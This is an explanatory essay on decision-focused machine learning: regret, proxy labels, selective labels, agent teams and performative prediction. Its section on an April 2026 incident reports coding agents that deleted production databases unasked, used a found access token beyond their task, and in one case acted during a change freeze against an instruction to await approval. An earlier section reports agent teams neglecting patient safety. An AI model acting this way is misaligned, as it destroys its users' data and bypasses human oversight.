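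### When separate prediction does better

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that training on decisions can work less well than training on prediction error. In their simple example, the best decision changes when x passes a threshold. The model has the correct form, but the threshold has to be estimated from data. As the number of examples n grew, regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n with ordinary least squares, but only in proportion to 1/n^(2/3) with training on decisions. A thousand times as much data would therefore cut regret by a factor of about 1,000 with least squares and about 100 with training on decisions.

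Training on decisions is slower because it ignores useful information. It compares two thresholds only by the choices they lead to in the observed cases. If both thresholds lie between the same two neighbouring cases, they lead to identical choices, and the method can't distinguish between them. Least squares often can, because it uses the size of every observed cost.

Hu and colleagues also ran a routing experiment on a grid like Elmachtoub and Grigas's, with up to 1,000 training examples. When they used a linear model with the right terms, least squares did better than SPO+. When they left out the terms needed for the curved relationship, SPO+ did better, but its decisions were still sometimes poor. The most realistic comparison used a flexible model that could approximate many shapes. Least squares again did better than SPO+, and only slightly worse than it had with the right linear model.

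Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reached a similar conclusion for problems with nonlinear costs. If the model has the right form and there is enough data, separate prediction has lower regret across the whole distribution, including the worst outcomes. If the model has the wrong form, the order reverses.

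That result implied that even a tiny mismatch would reverse the ranking of the two methods, which is hard to apply because no real model is exactly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) replaced this sudden switch with a gradual one. Separate prediction can still do better when the model is nearly right, and training on decisions does better when the mismatch is large enough. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) likewise treats some mismatch as normal and compares its size with the noise in the data.

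For the bank, these results favour a flexible fraud model with a cut-off calculated separately for each payment. This approach is also practical because, as Hu and colleagues point out, people can examine a prediction and reuse it when the circumstances of the decision change. The bank can use the same 5% probability for an ordinary payment and for the hospital supplier, whereas a model trained directly on costs of $5 and $500 would need retraining if either cost changed. The case for decision-focused training is stronger when the model has to be simple, perhaps so that people can understand it, or when the decision is as complicated as choosing 300 women out of 3,000.

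Neither approach can account for costs that the developers don't know about. A model trained to minimise regret would still block the payment to the hospital supplier if the bank assumed that every wrong block costs $5.

Average regret can hide rare disasters, just as average accuracy does. Suppose one model has a regret of $2 on each of 100 decisions, while another has no regret on 99 and $100 on the last. The second model has the lower average regret, $1 compared with $2. But over each model's worst five decisions, the second averages $20 and the first still averages $2. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods minimise average regret, and instead trains models to minimise the average over the worst cases. A rare case can still influence this training only if it is in the data.

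### Which detection errors matter to a car

Many self-driving cars have a perception model that detects objects and a planner that chooses a path around them. Suppose one perception model misses a parked car 60 metres behind the vehicle, and another misses a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. The two models score the same on a simple count of errors, although only the second error is likely to kill someone.

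*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring detections by their influence on the planner. The score compares what the planner would do given the detected objects with what it would do given the real ones. Missing the parked car would change almost nothing, but missing the pedestrian could turn a plan to brake into a plan to keep going. Non-experts who were asked to judge detection errors agreed with the new score significantly more often than with the standard ones.

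A score like this is reliable only if the planner is. If a planner ignored pedestrians, failing to detect one would seem harmless. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends that developers verify the planner first and compare scores only if they come from the same planner. This dependence on the planner is a serious limitation because planners can fail even when perception works, as Seyam and colleagues found with DiffusionDrive. It is probably safest to use such scores alongside ordinary detection tests.

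### Decisions about people

The methods above assume that a prediction is a suitable basis for the decision. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) dispute this for many decisions about people. They use the term "predictive optimization" for automated decision-making in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and the prediction determines how an organisation treats them. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including systems that inform decisions about bail, job interviews, loans and child abuse investigations.

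"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that using predictions about people to make decisions about them has seven flaws that better engineering can't easily fix. Some concern how predictions relate to decisions. A correct prediction can lead to a harmful intervention, a decision can change the predicted outcome, and the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the organisation cares about.

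Another flaw is distribution shift, which can make a cost-based cut-off badly wrong. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in American pretrial decisions, was built on cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. If a score corresponded to a 30% risk in the original data, a tenfold fall in the odds of reoffending would reduce the real risk to about 4%. A court that kept the old cut-off would detain many people whose risk was far below the level it intended.

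Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people's futures are hard to predict, that accuracy differs between demographic groups, and that people can game a system. For example, a proposed score for allocating kidneys made a transplant more likely for patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, which would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidney function. People also often can't contest a decision. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and left them with large debts and no effective way to appeal. Proper appeals would take time and money, which would reduce the savings that make automation attractive.

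The conclusion of *Against Predictive Optimization* has changed between versions. The 2022 draft argued that these flaws make such systems "presumptively illegitimate". The 2023 summary argues that developers should have to explain how they avoid the flaws. The 2024 journal version argues that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise.

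Decisions made without a model also involve prediction. A judge who sets bail without one still has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, and that guess may be inaccurate, biased and hard to challenge. This is a good reason to compare a system with the people or rules it would replace, but it doesn't justify any particular system. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anybody notices.

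A second answer is that some systems can meet the burden. ARMMAN's system fits the definition, because it predicts how individual women will behave and decides who gets a call. Its developers tested it in randomised trials that measured what happened to the women, and the decision-trained version did better than both the accuracy-trained version and making no calls. But the stakes were low, since a woman missed a phone call if the prediction was wrong. An error in a bail hearing can put someone in jail, and good results in a randomised trial would not give that person a way to appeal.

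The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. All four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a paper with more than 30 authors that connects prediction with the study of interventions. Testing a system as an intervention means measuring whether people end up better off, as the ARMMAN trials did. Such tests are still uncommon. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as "a nascent effort" and finds few of high quality.

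## Models that know too little about the people and systems around them

A bank that doesn't know about a hospital's delivery will misjudge the harm of blocking the payment. Developers can also know too little about where their training data came from. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

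### Treatment that hides a risk

One of the project's methods produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average.

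The death rate in the data therefore depends on the care as well as on the illness:

P(death | asthma) = P(intensive care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, intensive care) + P(ordinary care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, ordinary care)

Suppose 95% of patients with asthma get intensive care and 4% of those die, while 30% die without it. (These numbers are invented.) The overall rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30%, or 5.3%, about half the average of 10.9% in one of the project's data sets. A prediction of 5.3% is correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthma this way. But if a hospital used it to send these patients home, 30% would die. More data would only make the 5.3% estimate more precise. The prediction would also pass an ordinary test, because the patients in the test had the same care.

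The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had the same asthma error, but they could see and change its weight on asthma. They also knew how to repair the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about similar errors they couldn't see, perhaps for pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive treatment.

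Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was also accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts. On 14,199 patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. An expert can correct a misleading curve by redrawing it.

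But someone has to notice the problem first. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. If intensive care had only reduced these patients' risk from very high to fairly high, the curve would have looked plausible. The data probably also contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so an expert would have little evidence for how to redraw the curve.

The unrepaired model is still right for some purposes. Caruana (2022) calls it correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get.

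### Spending as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. They choose the patients with commercial algorithms, and by industry estimates they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

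Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

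The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distance from care, distrust and bias among doctors. More accurate cost predictions would have reproduced this gap.

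To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same data. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
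| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels would have looked reasonable in an ordinary test, but the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high with the last label as with the first. Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

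The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the company then tried a label that combined health with costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version. The 84% figure comes from existing records, so it is not evidence that sicker patients later received more help.

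Chronic illness is also a stand-in for how much the programme would improve a patient's health, and the sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most. ARMMAN faced the same problem, since the women least likely to listen to its messages were not necessarily those a phone call would help most.

### Components that adapt to each other's errors

Many models take their inputs from other models, often built by different teams. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting problems, drawing on experience at Google. One is entanglement, where changing one input or component alters how the others work, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. Another is undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, for example by reading it from a log file.

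Suppose the bank's fraud scores are twice as high as the true probabilities. A second team reads the scores from a log without the first team's knowledge, and has found by trial and error that blocking payments that score above 2% works best. That cut-off corresponds to a true risk of 1%, which is right for the bank's costs. The first team then corrects its scores, and its tests show only an improvement. But the second team's system, still using the 2% cut-off, now lets through payments with a true risk between 1% and 2%. Letting through a payment with a 1.5% risk has an expected cost of $7.50, compared with $4.93 for blocking it.

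Sculley and colleagues recommend access controls, so that developers know who uses a model's output. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old output until its users have tested the new one, although the copy can go out of date and takes effort to maintain.

Retraining the second system would solve the bank's problem, but it isn't always enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes one model better and a later model worse, even after the later model has been retrained. They split the later model's excess loss into three parts:

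excess loss = (A − lowest possible loss) + (B − A) + (C − B)

Here A is the lowest loss that any later model could reach with the earlier model's output, B is the lowest that the chosen type of model could reach, and C is the loss of the model that training actually produces. An improvement to the earlier model can increase any of them:

- A rises if the new output leaves out something useful. An image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by describing all dogs in nearly the same way, which would ruin a later model that identifies breeds.
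- B − A rises if using the better output takes a curved boundary and the later model can draw only straight lines.
- C − B rises if the later model needs more training examples to use the better output than its developers have.

Models that work side by side can cause the same trouble. Suppose three models vote on each payment. Each is wrong on 10% of payments, but no two are wrong on the same one, so the majority is always right. The developers then replace the first model with one that is wrong on only 8% of payments, all of which the second model also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong on 8% of payments. Changing how the votes count would help little, because when the first two models both disagree with the third, they are right more often than not.

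Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. Developers can catch these improvements by testing the whole system after each change, if they know which components belong to it.

### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. When several agents share a job, each may see only part of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that ran on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

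In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals conflicted because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over savings.

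The teams chose much less safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, found that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three steps. The researchers attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each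 agent keeps to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. This statistical adjustment is weaker evidence of the cause than an experiment would be.

Their tests of remedies are more direct. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it did not lead to more testing. Combining the two remedies raised the share by 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

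The results were less clear on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. The gaps there ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three steps consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The teams had worse results overall in all four.

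In the computing-budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more than the budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more idle agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When a lead agent was added and instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

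### The database deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

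The agent's instructions left out at least two important facts, one of which was that the volume held live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits what happened.

The other was how much the token allowed. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The token had access to everything in the account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. (Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens.)

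However, the agent's instructions did include a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. As the model quoted it, the rule was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover deleting a volume. But its purpose was clear enough, and the agent could have checked Railway's documentation to see what a deletion would do.

A note in the prompt about the live data might have prevented this deletion, but a token that worked only for domains would have prevented it whatever the agent assumed. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

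Two similar incidents involved different gaps in context. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on an engineer's new laptop left Claude Code unable to tell the real system from duplicates, and it erased the real one. Better information would probably have prevented that. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes, even though it had an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval.

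### Agents that have the information and do not use it

Paliskara and colleagues used a fully booked clinic to show how much complete information helps. Urgent patients called the clinic, and each had a separate agent. To book an urgent patient in time, the agent had to reschedule a routine patient. The facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls in half the scenarios and in a single call in the other half.

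For GPT-5.6-sol, missing information explained most of the problem. Its teams succeeded in 56.9% of cases when the facts were scattered and 92.8% when they came together. For Opus 5, the same change made almost no difference (70.2% and 71.1%), while its coordinator succeeded in about 84% of cases either way. In 57% of the scattered cases where Opus 5 teams missed an urgent patient, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action. In most missed cases, the agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another and had only shared notes and the calendar.

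More explicit instructions helped much more. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and make the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, above the 84.3% of a coordinator without these instructions. The added context was about the clinic's priorities rather than the patients.

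Sending information to an agent also doesn't guarantee that it arrives in time. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as only a side dish. In 94–99% of the team runs that completed an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it, but in only 47–67% had that agent received it by then. Of the agents that had received it, 32–44% did not honour it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share of runs that honoured the request from 45.5% to 73.1%.

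Extra information can also make a group do worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made the agents avoid the nearly empty road and crowd onto the other. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road.

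The agents had similar models and the same warning, so they reacted in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of how much context agents have from the effect of sharing the same context. Groups of nine agents chose which resource to request, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Agents in some groups all saw the same arbitrary number in their prompts, while agents in other groups each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs with a common number, 6.00 with no number and 7.25 with different numbers. Groups running Gemini averaged 5.50 with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers, but agents running Haiku chose the same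 resource every time.

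## Outcomes that are never seen, or that the decision itself changes

Even with more context, a bank would not know whether the payments it blocked were legitimate, because a payment that never went through has no outcome to record. Lenders have the same problem, called selective labels, with applicants they turn down, and courts have it with defendants they keep in jail.

Let Y be the true outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for an honest payment) and D the decision (1 to approve, 0 to block). The bank sees Y only when D is 1. A model trained on its records therefore estimates the fraud rate among approved payments, P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1), where x stands for the recorded facts. The bank needs the rate among all payments:

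P(Y = 1 | x) = P(D = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, D = 0)

The records don't show what fraction of the blocked payments were fraudulent. Suppose the bank approved 80% of payments of some type, and 2% of the approved payments turned out to be fraudulent. The overall fraud rate could be as low as 1.6%, if every blocked payment was honest, or as high as 21.6%, if every one was fraudulent. Even a thousand times as many records would not narrow this range.

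If past decisions depended only on x and chance, blocked and approved payments with the same x have the same fraud rate, so the approved payments can be used to estimate fraud among the blocked ones. But people often decide using facts that nobody records, such as a loan applicant's evasive answers, and then approved and rejected cases with the same x can have different outcomes. A fixed rule that blocks every payment with certain features causes a different problem, because it leaves no approved payments with those features for comparison.

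### Why retraining may never correct a wrong rejection

If a bank wrongly approves a type of payment, the losses soon appear in its data, but if it wrongly blocks one, no sign of the mistake appears. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a model can keep making the second kind of error forever, even if its developers retrain it after every new label.

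In their proof, one kind of case makes up a tenth of all arrivals and has nothing in common with the rest, so the model can learn about it only from its own labels. Its true value is slightly above the cut-off, so the right decision is to accept it. The model starts with some randomly chosen labelled cases of every kind. Suppose it has 100 of this kind, a single label has a random error of about 1, and the true value is 0.05 above the cut-off. The average of the 100 labels has a standard error of 0.1, so there is a 31% chance that the estimate falls below the cut-off. If it does, the model rejects every later case of this kind, gets no more labels for it, and never changes the estimate. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of cases.

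The theorem covers only values close to the cut-off, where each mistake costs the bank little. Larger errors require more misleading initial data, such as data the bank collected just before a short burst of fraud ended.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least 2000 under the name "apple tasting". Someone who sorts apples can find out whether one is good only by biting into it. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) explains how this differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a learner always sees the result of the action it took. In apple tasting, a bank learns how both decisions would have turned out if it approves a payment, but learns nothing about either if it blocks the payment.

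The original apple-tasting remedy was to accept at random some cases the model would otherwise reject, less often over time. Jiang and colleagues propose accepting a case if its estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty is above the cut-off. The margin is large for cases unlike those already labelled and shrinks as labels come in, so the method stops accepting extra cases where it has enough evidence. It needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the average loss down to ε, while their guarantee for training once on an initial sample needs on the order of 1/ε³.

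They tested it on ten public data sets with known labels, hiding the labels of rejected cases. With linear models and a cut-off that half the cases passed, the total loss on a bank-marketing data set fell from 164 with plain retraining to 75 with their method. With logistic regression on the same data, the two methods did equally well (23.2 each). Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2007 study of spam filtering in which plain retraining did better than the original apple-tasting method.

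### Releasing a few payments at random

Suppose the bank's model puts the fraud rate at 3% in a group of 10,000 payments where the true rate is 0.1%. The bank's cut-off is about 1%, so it blocks them all. Blocking the 9,990 honest payments costs the bank $49,950, while approving the whole group would have cost $5,000 for the ten frauds. Each time such a group comes through, the bank loses about $45,000 more than it would have by approving it, and its records don't show this loss.

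Now suppose that the bank releases 100 of these payments, chosen at random. The expected cost in fraud is $50 if the true rate is 0.1% and $1,500 if it is 3%. (The bank also saves nearly $500 by not blocking honest customers, so the trial pays for itself if the model is wrong.) The chance of seeing no fraud among the 100 is

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90.5% if the rate is 0.1%, and 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% if the rate is 3%

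A clean result therefore favours the lower rate by about 19 to 1, and a second clean batch would raise this to about 360 to 1. These ratios compare only two particular rates. By the rule of three, 100 payments without a fraud are consistent with any rate up to about 3%, and the bank would need about 300 fraud-free payments to be confident that the rate is below its 1% cut-off.

The same method is almost useless for finding the bank's unusual frauds, which make up ten payments in a million. A random sample of 100 payments would include one about once in 1,000 attempts. A sample with none would be 99.9% likely if this kind of fraud existed and 100% likely if it did not, so it would give the bank almost no evidence either way. The bank would have to release about 100,000 payments, on average, to include one such fraud. If 3% of those payments were ordinary frauds, this would cost $1.5 million.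 Even then, the bank would learn of the unusual fraud only if the customer noticed and reported it.

A bank can sometimes get the label another way, such as by phoning the customer before deciding, but a lender can't, because an applicant who never gets a loan has no repayment record.

How long to keep experimenting depends on how much the future counts. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for a group whose members all look alike. Each acceptance brings an immediate gain or loss, plus information that could improve later decisions. If later gains count for less than immediate ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence builds up. Once it stops accepting, it never starts again, because no new evidence can arrive. Even the best policy can therefore leave a wrong rejection in place permanently, if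 the expected losses from further acceptances outweigh the expected benefit of the information. If the distant future counts as much as the present, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting.

### Recording the odds of each decision

Random decisions are much more useful if the system records how likely each one was. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built a Microsoft service that does this. For every decision, it stores the context x, the action a, the reward r and the probability p with which it chose that action. Developers can then estimate how well any other rule π would have done, without running it:

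estimated reward of π = (1/N) × (the sum of r/p over the cases where π would have chosen the same action)

Importance sampling uses the same correction. If the bank releases 1% of its blocked payments and loses $50 to fraud among them, each released payment represents 100 blocked ones, so the bank can expect to lose $5,000 by approving them all. The weights also magnify the effect of chance, since one more fraud of $500 in the sample would add $50,000 to the estimate.

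One set of records can be used to test many rules, because the error grows only with the logarithm of their number. An ordinary A/B test gives information only about the rules it runs. However, the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of choosing an action. If that probability is zero for some action, no amount of data is enough. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that records can attribute choices to the algorithm that it didn't make. For example, editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system would record their choice as the algorithm's.

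In two live trials on content recommendation, the service raised click-through rates by 25–30%. A poor choice of headline does little harm, so experimenting was easy in this setting.

### Learning from people who decide differently

Courts can't release defendants at random to improve a model, but some assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which gave the problem its name, uses these differences to compare a model with human judges.

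Their method, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100, and 12 of those 80 fail to return to court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten that the model ranks as riskiest, and count how many of the other 80 failed to return. These outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 80. If the count is nine, the model would have done better than the stricter judge with the same number of releases. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants. The method also can't evaluate a model that would release more than 90 of 100 defendants.

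D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry from a job with a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether the model or the loan officers were right when the model was stricter, but when it was more lenient, there was no loan and so no record. If the officers refused a loan that the model would have approved in 5% of all applications, those applicants might all have defaulted or all have repaid. With both kinds of mistake counted equally, the difference in error rates between the model and the officers could therefore fall anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide.

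D'Amour recommends a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomises whether a human decision-maker, such as a judge or loan officer, sees the model's advice. The human still makes every decision. The method identifies exactly how much the advice improves decisions, as long as the advice affects outcomes only through the decision. It gives only a range for the improvement from a model acting alone.

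In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) train a model on such differences. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 similar applicants. The first approves 90, of whom 3 default and 87 repay. The second approves 91, of whom 1 defaults and 90 repay. The first officer's results show that at least 3 applicants in 100 would default, and the second's show that at most 10 would, because 90 repaid. The default rate is therefore between 3% and 10%. The first officer's results alone would give a range of 3–13%, and the second's alone 1–10%.

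A single answer takes a much stronger assumption. Chen and colleagues show that the default rate equals a simple ratio if the unrecorded facts that affect the officers' disagreements are unrelated to those that affect repayment. With two officers, it is

(approved defaults, lenient officer − approved defaults, strict officer) / (approvals, lenient officer − approvals, strict officer)

If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one does, this is the default rate among applicants whom only the lenient officer approves. The assumption amounts to treating these borderline applicants as typical of everybody, and Chen and colleagues concede that it will often be wrong.

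In tests of both approaches on 10,459 real home-loan records with ten simulated decision-makers, training on the range of possible rates worked better than training on the single answer, even when the strong assumption was true, probably because the ratio is hard to estimate. The advantage over training on approved loans alone grew as the simulated decision-makers relied more on unrecorded facts.

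### Treating agreement as a label

Some cases never get a label because no expert would make the decision that would reveal it. In New Hampshire, for example, courts may refuse bail outright to people arrested for murder. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome.

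One study used 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The researchers first trained a model to predict the staff's decisions. If it gave a call less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they labelled that call low-risk and added it to the training data for a second model. This changed little on the real data, which had few calls that staff were nearly certain to dismiss. It helped much more in a partly simulated version with many such calls. In that version, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and an ordinary test on labelled cases did not reveal the problem.

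The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) present a later, fuller version in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They acknowledge that experts may instead agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't distinguish the two cases. Their version also checks whether an apparent consensus depends on only one or two people, which matters when a single expert handles each case.

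This approach would make things worse for the bank. Agreement among past decisions is evidence of fraud only if the people who made them had some independent way of knowing which payments were fraudulent. Here the model blocked all 10,000 payments in the group, so the past decisions agree perfectly and the method would label every payment as fraud.

### When random release is unacceptable

The bank can release 100 payments because the worst likely loss is a few thousand dollars, which the bank itself can pay. If a court released a dangerous defendant at random, the defendant could harm someone who had no part in the decision and whom nobody could compensate. Similar harm could result from withholding a treatment that doctors have good reason to think works, or from letting a self-driving car ignore a warning in traffic to find out whether it was false.

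It is less clear whether random approvals are justified in lending. They give some applicants loans that the lender would otherwise have refused, but an applicant who can't repay ends up with a damaged credit record, and the lender loses money. A lender could limit the harm by starting with small loans, although repaying a small loan is weaker evidence that the applicant would repay a large one.

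Random decisions are usually easier to justify when they are concentrated on borderline cases, since reasonable people already disagree about these. But the system then learns nothing about the cases it rejects by the widest margin. If the bank randomly released only payments that scored just above its 1% cut-off, it would never test the group that its model wrongly scores at 3%.

### Predictions that change what they predict

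In the examples so far, the bank's decision didn't affect whether a payment was honest or fraudulent. Many other predictions change the outcome because people act on them. For example, a patient's chance of survival can depend on how a doctor responds to a predicted risk.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model with parameters θ leads to a distribution of cases D(θ), which may differ from the one it was trained on. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk, the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

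PR(θ) = the expected loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Developers can't compute this before deployment, so they usually train on current data, deploy the model, collect new data and retrain. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment gives the same model.

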